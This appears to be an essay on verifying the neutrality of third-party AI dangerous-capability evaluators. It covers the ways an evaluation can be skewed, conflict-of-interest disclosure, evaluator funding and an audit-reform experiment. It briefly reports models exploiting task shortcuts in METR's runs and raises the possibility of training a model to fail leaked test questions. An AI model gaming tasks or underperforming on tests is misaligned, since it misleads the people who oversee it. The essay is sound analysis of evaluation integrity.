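# Can an evaluator's neutrality be verified rather than assumed?

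## What neutrality means and where an evaluation can be bent

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the test and reports the result. Evaluators cannot safely let a model carry out a real attack, so they use proxy tasks that call for the same abilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual sequence: list the ways a model could cause harm, design the proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and, if it can, take some action, such as holding back the release. The paper also points out that this approach assumes a model probably lacks a dangerous ability if evaluators cannot get it to do well on the proxy tasks. But a model can also score poorly because the evaluator did not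 try very hard, which is a good reason to care who the evaluator is.

Developers test their own models, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes outside testing as a complement to that internal work in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). A third-party evaluator is separate from the developer. Some are government bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, both listed as testing partners in OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Others are nonprofits such as METR, which is funded by donations, or private firms such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability. The developer often decides whether outside testing happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company brings in third parties "when available and feasible" if it decides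 that a model warrants deeper testing.

Evaluation results can lead to large decisions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused some internal work with Astra, a model it had not yet released, in August of that year. Based on its own tests and expert opinion, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High" on its scale of cyber ability. The pause covered internal work that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

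### Independence, neutrality, competence and accuracy

People who call an evaluator independent often mean several things at once. Independence is the absence of ties (money, ownership, employment, a need for access) that would give the evaluator a reason to prefer one result. Any such tie is a conflict of interest, whether or not it sways the evaluator. Neutrality means that the evaluator's choices and report do not depend on whom the result helps or harms. Competence is the skill to run the test well, and accuracy means that the reported result matches what the model can do.

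These qualities are easy to conflate. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* credits third-party evaluations with "legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts of interest". The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, lists independence of judgment separately from technical rigour and expertise. Listing them separately is better, because an evaluator can have one of these qualities without the others.

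A neutral evaluator can still get the answer wrong by doing too little elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites AISI cyber tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million because the money had run out would have unintentionally understated the danger. This is probably common, since outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

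An evaluator can also have ties and behave neutrally. METR has received access and tokens from companies whose risks it assesses. It says its highest priority is that its assessments be "accurate and impartial", which are separate qualities, and it undertakes to disclose the conflicts it cannot remove. The ties are a reason to examine METR's work more closely, but they don't show whether it is biased. OpenAI's staff had the closest tie of all when they reported in August 2026 that their own model might be too dangerous to handle under existing rules. That looks like neutrality against their employer's interests, although news of a formidable model also advertises the company.

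A retired professor might have no money in AI, no employer and no need for access, but have spent ten years predicting that AI will cause a catastrophe. Her disclosure form would be blank, and she might still judge every close call in favor of her prediction. Another evaluator might settle on a reassuring verdict before starting and then happen to test a harmless model. The report would be accurate, but the evaluator would have written the same one about a dangerous model. Competence doesn't protect against bias either, because a skilled evaluator knows best which setting to leave alone to get a preferred result.

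### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron and hires a firm, Calder Labs, to test whether Heron can break into company networks. (Both are invented.) Calder wants the next contract and would rather deliver good news. It can tilt the result without falsifying anything, through eight ordinary decisions it has to make.

**Choice of threat and test.** Calder can pick a simulated network on which it expects Heron to fail. Two real tests of one model, GPT-6 Astra, show how much this choice matters. Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the same model had taken over a hardened simulated company network, with no deliberately planted way in, in every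 completed run. The targets differed, so both reports can be correct. But an evaluator who could guess how each test would come out could choose the verdict by choosing the test. To check for this, a reviewer can look for a dated list of the tests Calder considered, with its reasons for rejecting those it didn't use.

**Elicitation effort.** Calder can keep the token budget low and leave the default prompts in place. Its records would show this if it followed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which NAAIMES, a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. A score that was still rising when Calder stopped adding tokens would be suspicious.

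**Threshold.** Somebody has to decide which score counts as dangerous. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, so an evaluator must define "many" and "hardened" in measurable terms. If Calder does this after seeing Heron's results, it can set the threshold just above them. Pre-registration would expose this, because it requires filing a time-stamped plan of tests, analysis and decision rules before anyone knows the results. AISI has said it aims to define in advance which results would count as exceeding the threshold.

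**Access to the test questions.** A held-out test set is a set of questions kept from the developer, and its custodian holds the questions and controls access to them. If Calder leaks the questions, the developer can train Heron to refuse or fail those specific tasks. A leak can leave traces in the custodian's access log and in the model's output. OpenAI suggests checking whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it. Such details point to contamination, meaning that test material or close copies of it reached the training data.

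**Scoring.** Many answers are partly right, and another AI model often marks them. A harsh marking guide makes Heron look weaker. NAAIMES wants evaluators to keep the marker's logs and compare its marks with human judgement on a representative sample. That comparison is more convincing if someone other than the evaluator re-marks a random sample.

**Exclusion of runs.** Calder can exclude Heron's successful break-ins by classing them as technical faults. Honest evaluators drop runs too, and the effect can be large. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Both figures are public, so readers can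 dispute the exclusion. To check Calder's exclusions, an outsider would need the log of every run, including unfinished runs, with each labelled at the start as a debugging, development or final run. NAAIMES recommends such labels, which make it harder to reclassify an unwelcome final run as debugging or development afterwards.

The **wording** of a summary can claim more than the evaluation showed. "Heron did not get in during 20 attempts on this budget" can become "Heron cannot breach company networks". Steph Batalis, a researcher on AI and biology, recommends asking what the evaluators measured and which claims that supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum's list of common reasoning flaws includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Comparing the summary with the numbers behind it reveals the overstatement, and earlier drafts, with the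 developer's comments on them, would show who introduced it.

**The decision to publish.** Calder can publish the reassuring reports and withhold the others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, and that public information rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Outsiders can't inspect an unpublished report, and they could tell that one was missing only if the test had been entered beforehand in a registry, a lasting record of studies from which nobody can quietly delete the failures.

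Not all of these traces can be public. AISI summarises an article in which its Canadian counterpart argues that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold details, such as biological or cyber test data, that could help an attacker or contaminate later tests. Some of the checking therefore has to be done privately, by someone outsiders must also trust.

Calder leaned towards reassurance, but other evaluators could have reasons to lean towards alarm. A security firm may have defences to sell, a nonprofit may have donors who fear AI, and a government institute may have a budget to defend. They could use the same eight decisions to skew an evaluation towards alarm.

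| Decision | How to make Heron look more dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| Threat and test | Use a weakly defended network and call it typical |
| Elicitation | Tune the prompts on the very tasks that give the final score |
| Threshold | Lower the line after seeing the results |
| Test questions | Use public tasks whose solutions Heron met in training |
| Scoring | Give full credit for half an attack, or for a shortcut |
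| Exclusion | Write off failed runs as technical faults |
| Wording | Turn "took over one simulated network" into "can take over companies" |
| Publication | Publish the one frightening test out of five |

Evaluators can also err in this direction by accident. NAAIMES describes tuning on the scored tasks as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation, and tells evaluators to keep separate sets of questions for exploring, tuning and final scoring. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a router fault in AISI's December test let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature, for technical reasons, and no human defenders were on duty. AISI published all this itself, along with the opposite caution that a bigger budget might have improved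 the results. An institute trying to cause alarm would have had reason to leave out the router fault, so disclosing it counts somewhat in AISI's favour. It doesn't settle the matter, because an evaluator might admit small faults to make readers trust the rest.

### Motives and records

Calder Labs may have stopped at 10 million tokens to protect its contract, or because it ran out of time. Nobody can observe the reason, and its own staff may not be sure of it. But its stopping point is on record, and so is its planned stopping point if it lodged a plan. An outsider who wants to test neutrality has to test this kind of conduct, and can do so only against a stated list of ways to cheat. The outsider can check, for example, whether the threshold moved, whether any runs are missing and who opened the test set. An evaluator who passes on all eight points may still have cheated in a way the list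 doesn't cover.

How much a clean result is worth depends on how easily a biased evaluator could have got one too. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of neutrality after a pass = odds before × P(pass if neutral) ÷ P(pass if biased)

Suppose an outsider thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be neutral or biased, and neutral evaluators pass a set of checks 95% of the time, since even honest people sometimes lose files. If biased evaluators pass half the time, a pass raises the probability of neutrality from 50% to about 66%. If they know the checks, cheat elsewhere and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 51%. These percentages are made up, but in real checks too, a pass is evidence of neutrality rather than proof, and it is strong evidence only when biased evaluators find the checks hard to pass. A fail doesn't prove bias either, especially where honest evaluators keep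 poor records.

One reasonable argument is that reputation makes verification unnecessary. Evaluators report to the same readers year after year, and one caught shading a result would lose the trust that gives its reports value. People rely on surveyors and newspapers in this way without asking to see their notes. Relying on reputation also takes few resources and doesn't expose sensitive material to strangers.

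Relying on an evaluator's reputation requires someone to be able to check whether its past judgments were right. In a 2024 discussion of forecasts of what future models will be able to do, Barnett and Thiergart noted that evaluators had no track records yet and might not have many generations of models in which to build them. Evaluators have published a good deal since then, but publishing a judgment doesn't show that it was right. If Calder clears Heron and nothing bad happens, perhaps Calder was right, or perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model. If Calder raises a false alarm and the developer shelves the model, nobody may ever learn that the alarm was false. Findings about what a model can do are easier to check, because a rival can try to replicate them with the same method or a new one. But the rival needs to know what Calder ran, on which version of Heron, and which runs it left out.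 Checking a reputation therefore depends on the same records as the checks that reputation was supposed to replace.

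## Disclosing conflicts of interest

The easiest record for an evaluator to publish is a list of its own ties. Medicine has long asked researchers for such lists. *Examination of Potential Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures by Contributors* quotes the US Institute of Medicine, which treats a conflict of interest as a risk to judgement rather than proof of bias.

### What a usable disclosure contains

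An outsider can't check the claim "We have no conflicts" without knowing what the evaluator counted as a conflict. A usable disclosure states who paid the evaluator, how much, when and for what. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for evaluation reports, includes the auditor's identity among the things every report should state. The American rules for federally funded health researchers are more detailed and, according to ETR's *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) Policy*, cover fees for services, shares, and income from patents and copyrights, including those of a researcher's spouse and dependent children. AI evaluators also need to disclose free model access and computing credits, which developers often give instead of money.

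| Tie | What to state | How an outsider could check | What could stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funders | Names, amounts, share of income | Funders' grant lists, tax filings | Where the funder got the money |
| Payment for the evaluation | Sum, payer, conditions | The contract, or a matching statement from the developer | Informal promises of more work |
| Free access and credits | Quantity, list price, end date | The developer's usage records | Whether the developer would withdraw them after a bad report |
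| Equity | Company, rough value, owner | The developer's shareholder records | Shares in a trust or private fund |
| Past and future jobs | Employers in recent years, offers, talks | CVs, old author lists, later job moves | Hopes that never became talks |
| Close personal ties | Partners, relatives, housemates at the developer | Colleagues' knowledge, and little else | Most friendships |
| Advisory work | Paid and unpaid roles | Credits in the developer's publications | Informal advice |

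The best check on several of these ties is for the other party to publish the same fact. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it will disclose payments for evaluations and require the developers to disclose them too. It had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, in November 2026.

The same policy reports that in 2025 Transluce received 6% of its revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing directly from AI developers. These figures are more useful than a statement that some donors work in the industry, which would not have told readers that Anthropic's employees supplied almost a third of the revenue. However, the policy counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave the money, so the percentages would leave out somebody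 who left with valuable shares and donated a month later.

A disclosure that covers only current jobs can miss conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises a checklist in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard that asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, and so can someone with an offer to start next month. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

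Bak-Coleman found three cases that the question missed. One evaluator was in talks about a job at Anthropic while working on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Another helped with a METR report that covered OpenAI shortly after leaving the company. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the company's own report on that model. Nothing in the three cases suggests that anyone skewed a result. Bak-Coleman worked from public web pages, which shows that an outsider can reconstruct much of an evaluator's employment history. For the job talks, he cites the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR had volunteered information that the checklist didn't ask for.

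The prospect of a future job is harder to address through disclosure, because an evaluator who only hopes for one has nothing to declare. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. A waiting period makes a future job less tempting, and outsiders can check employment dates to see whether people observed the wait.

A disclosure should also cover ties to competitors of the company being evaluated. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within the company. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, one of Goodfire's owners could benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. When American cardiology associations write treatment guidelines, they treat a tie to the maker of a competing product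 as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

Funding can also pass through intermediaries. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces ten million dollars that METR received from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had paid for that programme, and Gyges writes that Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. He suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but says he can't prove it. A disclosure that named only RAND would be accurate but would omit the reported link to Anthropic's investors, which readers might care about. A workable rule would be to name the original source whenever one donor provides most of the funding for an intermediary's programme.

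Readers who learn the name of such a donor know to look for bias, but not in which direction. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into reducing catastrophic risks from AI. A donor from that movement who also invests in Anthropic might gain financially from a reassuring report and feel vindicated by an alarming one.

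Some evaluators have other business with the developers they test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* discusses firms such as Scale AI that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. It includes a small simulation of how this could skew a ranking without any bad faith. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the human experts of two such firms. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models on 805 questions. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it only 49% of the time. Language models are a poor substitute for human experts, but people may well also favour answers that resemble their own. The post recommends a "Financial Incentive Statement", so that readers would at least know when an evaluator had supplied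 training data for a model it ranked.

### Checking declarations against payments

In American medicine, anyone can check whether doctors declare what they should by comparing their disclosures with company records. Drug and device makers have to report their payments to physicians, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments.

Disclosure is often incomplete. In *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*, 149 of 247 American physician authors had received more than $100, and only 28 of the 149 declared a conflict. Many of the undeclared sums were below $1,000, so some authors may have forgotten small payments, such as meals, or thought them irrelevant. That explanation is less plausible for *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, where 73 of 296 authors had received significant payments,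 with a median of about $30,000, and 37 of the 73 had disclosed nothing.

*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* covers the 2023 and 2024 meetings of another surgical society and reports that 88% of authors disclosed appropriately, but this includes the many who had no significant payments to disclose. Of the 165 who did have them, 82 disclosed nothing. Readers of AI evaluations should watch for the same problem, since a statement like "95% of our staff declared no conflict" doesn't show how many of those with conflicts declared them.

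Some groups disclose their conflicts much more fully. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* examined research on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease and found that, of 116 authors with relevant payments, 77% had disclosed all of those payments and 13% had disclosed none.

A payments register also leaves gaps. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* compared orthopaedic surgeons' declarations with Open Payments for royalties, speaking fees, paid consulting, research support and stock. It had to leave out employment, unpaid consulting and board seats because the database had no matching categories. A register for AI would miss friendships and discussions about future jobs for the same reason, but it would catch the payments that people most often fail to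 mention. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships in AI auditing. Medicine's experience suggests that developers should share that duty, since their accounts already list what they paid.

### Who funds the evaluations that developers cite

A 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, used information that evaluators and funders had already made public. It linked every evaluation in 75 system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model and its testing, to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside. There were few outside evaluators, the same ones recurred across developers, and in some cases a developer funded an evaluator that assessed its models.

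The study also tested whether funding was more concentrated than chance would make it. Even if funding were allocated at random, a few funders would appear several times, so the test compares the actual concentration with an estimate of what random allocation would produce. The actual concentration was significantly higher, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But random allocation is an easy standard to exceed, because foundations specialise and any young field is likely to depend on the few that took an early interest. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether AI evaluation is unusual, and none about whether the funders influenced any findings.

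Two evaluators with the same main funder may share a reason to favor the same conclusion. If a reader consults one for a second opinion on the other's findings, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

The map can include only disclosed funding. Funding could be more concentrated than it appears if the same hidden donors fund several evaluators, or less concentrated if many small donors go unlisted. Because the map relies on system cards, it also leaves out outside work that developers never cited. Counting evaluations also gives a quick automated test the same weight as a month of expert work.

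### Free tokens or market-rate pay

METR and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, have dealt with money from developers in nearly opposite ways.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and says that it cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It names many of its supporters, including The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and AISI, and has a small technical contract with the European AI Office. It uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test in METR's conflict policy for ties involving individual staff, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail.

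Under this policy, a developer has no payments to withhold from METR, and METR's managers don't have to worry about losing a customer. METR also says that independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising.

Gyges objects that tokens are worth cash, since they are the main thing AI companies sell. This is right, but it doesn't distinguish between two uses of tokens. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so the tokens for an evaluation are more like test material than a gift. Tokens for METR's other research and its engineering are a subsidy that a developer could withdraw. METR discloses both uses but gives no amounts on its public funding page. An annual figure for each developer, with the tokens for evaluations listed separately, would show how large a subsidy METR could lose.

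METR also has ties to AI companies that a ban on company money doesn't cover. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre which hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify anyone who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given a METR team equipment and workspace since October 2026. This is hardly a bribe, and working on company machines may keep secrets safer, but people who share an office tend to become friends.

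Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Under its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome and takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.

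This approach also has several advantages. A fee is a known sum for a specific piece of work, whereas free access can continue for years without anyone estimating its value. Fees can support more evaluators than a few foundations are likely to, and a well-paid evaluator can afford the staff and computing to test a model thoroughly. The ban on other grants removes an obvious way to reward a favourable report outside the contract.

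A ban on outcome-dependent pay still leaves evaluators with a reason to please their customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Apollo can be paid the same for good news and bad news this year and still fear that bad news will lose it next year's contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. An evaluator with one dominant customer would fail that test even if its fees didn't depend on its findings. Anthropic itself pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

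A single payment to METR in a developer's accounts would disprove its claim to take no company money. An outsider would have to read Apollo's contracts to confirm that its pay doesn't depend on results. METR also links to its full conflict policy, while Apollo publishes only some details of its internal one. On the present evidence, METR's approach is easier to check, and it removes the more worrying tie, payment from companies. The most useful single figure for either organisation would be the share of its work that would have to stop if a given developer withdrew everything it provides.

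### Experts who own shares

Many people who can test advanced models learned how at companies that build them, and AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Some people therefore argue that barring shareholders from evaluating models would exclude many qualified people. This is a serious argument, because a neutral evaluator is of little use without the skill to test a model well.

Evaluators usually respond by recusing people from evaluating particular companies. Transluce recuses people from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, either directly or through a spouse or dependant. A former OpenAI employee with OpenAI shares could still test a Google model. This keeps most people available, but it doesn't account for competition between developers. If Google's model looks dangerous and Google delays its release, OpenAI's shares may rise.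 Preventing this conflict would mean barring anyone with shares in one large developer from evaluating any of them, which would bring back the shortage of experts.

Selling the shares would solve the problem, though employees of private companies often can't sell freely. Another option is to divide the work, as the cardiology panels do. A shareholder could suggest attack methods or explain how a model works, while people without shares choose the final tests, set the threshold, score the answers and decide which runs to exclude. The shareholder might still steer colleagues towards an easy test, but they could overrule the suggestion, and a record of who made each decision would let outsiders check that the work was really divided this way.

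Disclosure could help show how many experts a strict rule would exclude. If evaluators published how many of their staff hold shares in each developer, readers could see whether the pool of experts without shares is as small as claimed. At present the claim is mostly an assertion, and people who hold shares have some reason to make it. Bak-Coleman also warns against treating the matter as settled once individuals have sold their shares, since staff, donors and money would still circulate among the same companies, charities and evaluators.

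### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether financial ties are associated with different results. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, so researchers can sort trials by funder and compare the outcomes. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled such comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews of medical evidence. Their review covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness about a quarter more often than others, and favourable overall conclusions about a third more often. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier edition of the review, based on 48 papers, found differences in the same direction.

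More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, and in 85 of 106 trials (80%) funded by industry together with others.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of supplements in infant formula, reports no significant link between funding and conclusions. In the review, 32 of the 40 industry trials reached a positive conclusion (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 trials with other declared funding (64%). That gap is about as large in relative terms as the one the Cochrane review found for effectiveness. But with only 11 trials in the second group, chance could easily have produced it, so the review is weak evidence for or against such a link.

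The average gap in success rates between company-sponsored drug trials and other trials is well established, but its cause is less clear. Companies may bias their trials, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or by leaving failures unpublished. They may also pay mainly for trials of drugs that already look promising, in which case sponsored trials would succeed more often even without bias.

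Even if bias caused the whole gap between sponsored and independent trials, knowing the sponsor would not reveal which trials were biased. Suppose 60 of every 100 independent trials reach a favourable conclusion, and sponsored trials do so a third more often, or 80 times in every 100. Sixty of those 80 would have been favourable anyway and 20 are favourable because of bias, but all 80 carry the same disclosure. A reader who discarded every sponsored trial would lose three sound favourable results for each biased one.

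This kind of comparison would be harder to make in AI evaluation. Trials of one class of drug are often similar enough to pool. AI evaluators use different tasks, budgets and thresholds, and models change every few months, so a difference between the results of paid and unpaid evaluators might come from the tests rather than the money.

### How disclosure affects advisers

Disclosure could do harm if it changes how people behave. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had been able to look more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The researchers disclosed the incentive for high estimates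 to some participants but not to others.

Advisers with an incentive to push the estimate up did so, and they pushed it up further when they knew the participant would be told about the incentive. Participants who were told discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. On average, disclosure left participants worse off and advisers better paid. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, and that they may feel entitled to because they have given fair warning.

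Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict often did so when they knew they would have to disclose it, apparently because they preferred to have nothing to declare. Sah later found that disclosure could make advice less biased where professional norms required advisers to put the client first. The original advisers could not avoid their conflict and had no professional reputation to protect.

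AI evaluators resemble the advisers in the later experiments more than those in the first, because they can refuse a payment or recuse a colleague, and they publish under their own names. A disclosure rule may therefore do much of its good by leading evaluators to refuse ties they would be embarrassed to disclose. It will do less about ties they can't avoid, such as their need for access to the model. Disclosing those ties might even make evaluators feel that they have already met their duty to be fair.

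The participants in the coin experiment had little to go on except the adviser's word, but readers of an AI evaluation can also check the evaluator's records if it releases them. In Bayes' rule, a disclosure affects the odds of neutrality before any checks. Suppose a reader gives an evaluator with no known ties odds of 4 to 1 of being neutral, and one with a job offer from the developer odds of 1 to 1. With the same pass rates as before (95% for neutral evaluators, 50% for biased ones), a pass raises the first evaluator's probability of neutrality to about 88% and the second's to about 66%. If stricter checks for the second evaluator cut the pass rate for biased evaluators to 10%, a pass would raise its probability to about 90%, slightly above the first evaluator's. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader might reasonably prefer a conflicted evaluator with open records to one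 with no apparent conflict that releases only its conclusions.

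## Who appoints, pays and re-checks the evaluator

An evaluator that discloses a fee from a developer still depends on that fee. A stronger remedy than disclosure is to change who chooses and pays the evaluator. In most markets for outside checking, the company being checked does both, so a reputation for leniency can attract customers.

Credit ratings are a familiar example, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the consequences. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed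 more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Congress created a board to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Three former heads of the American markets regulator testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

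AI developers are adopting the same arrangement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six of them have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, under an accord that doesn't define independence, as Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out. (Desai's own firm sells such audits.)

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who appoints and pays an evaluator comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit, based on three visits in which an auditor measures pollutants in the plant's air and water discharges. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The court that set up the system foresaw the conflict of interest, so it required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred audit firms from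 auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

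Working with the state regulator, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan enrolled 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old rules. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
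2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

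The accuracy score averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks across nine pollutants. Overstating one pollutant could therefore offset understating another, so a careless auditor might have scored well by luck.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this could happen. This let them compare two measurements of the same pollutant at the same point in the same plant. For particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), the auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

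If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met, the back-checks should have shown the same cluster of readings just below the limit. Pollution varies from week to week, so one mismatch proves little, but random variation would have pushed readings in both directions rather than mostly towards compliance.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported compliance in about 29 of every 100 readings. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100, but didn't end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed group still put 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

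About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions at both groups of plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower in the reformed group. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping them shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think the readings were genuine. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much emissions fell.

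### Which parts of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks separately. They introduced them together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups of plants, and these firms reported more violations at plants under the reformed scheme than at the others. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the difference, and neither can the extra income, since a firm could have spent it on better work in both groups.

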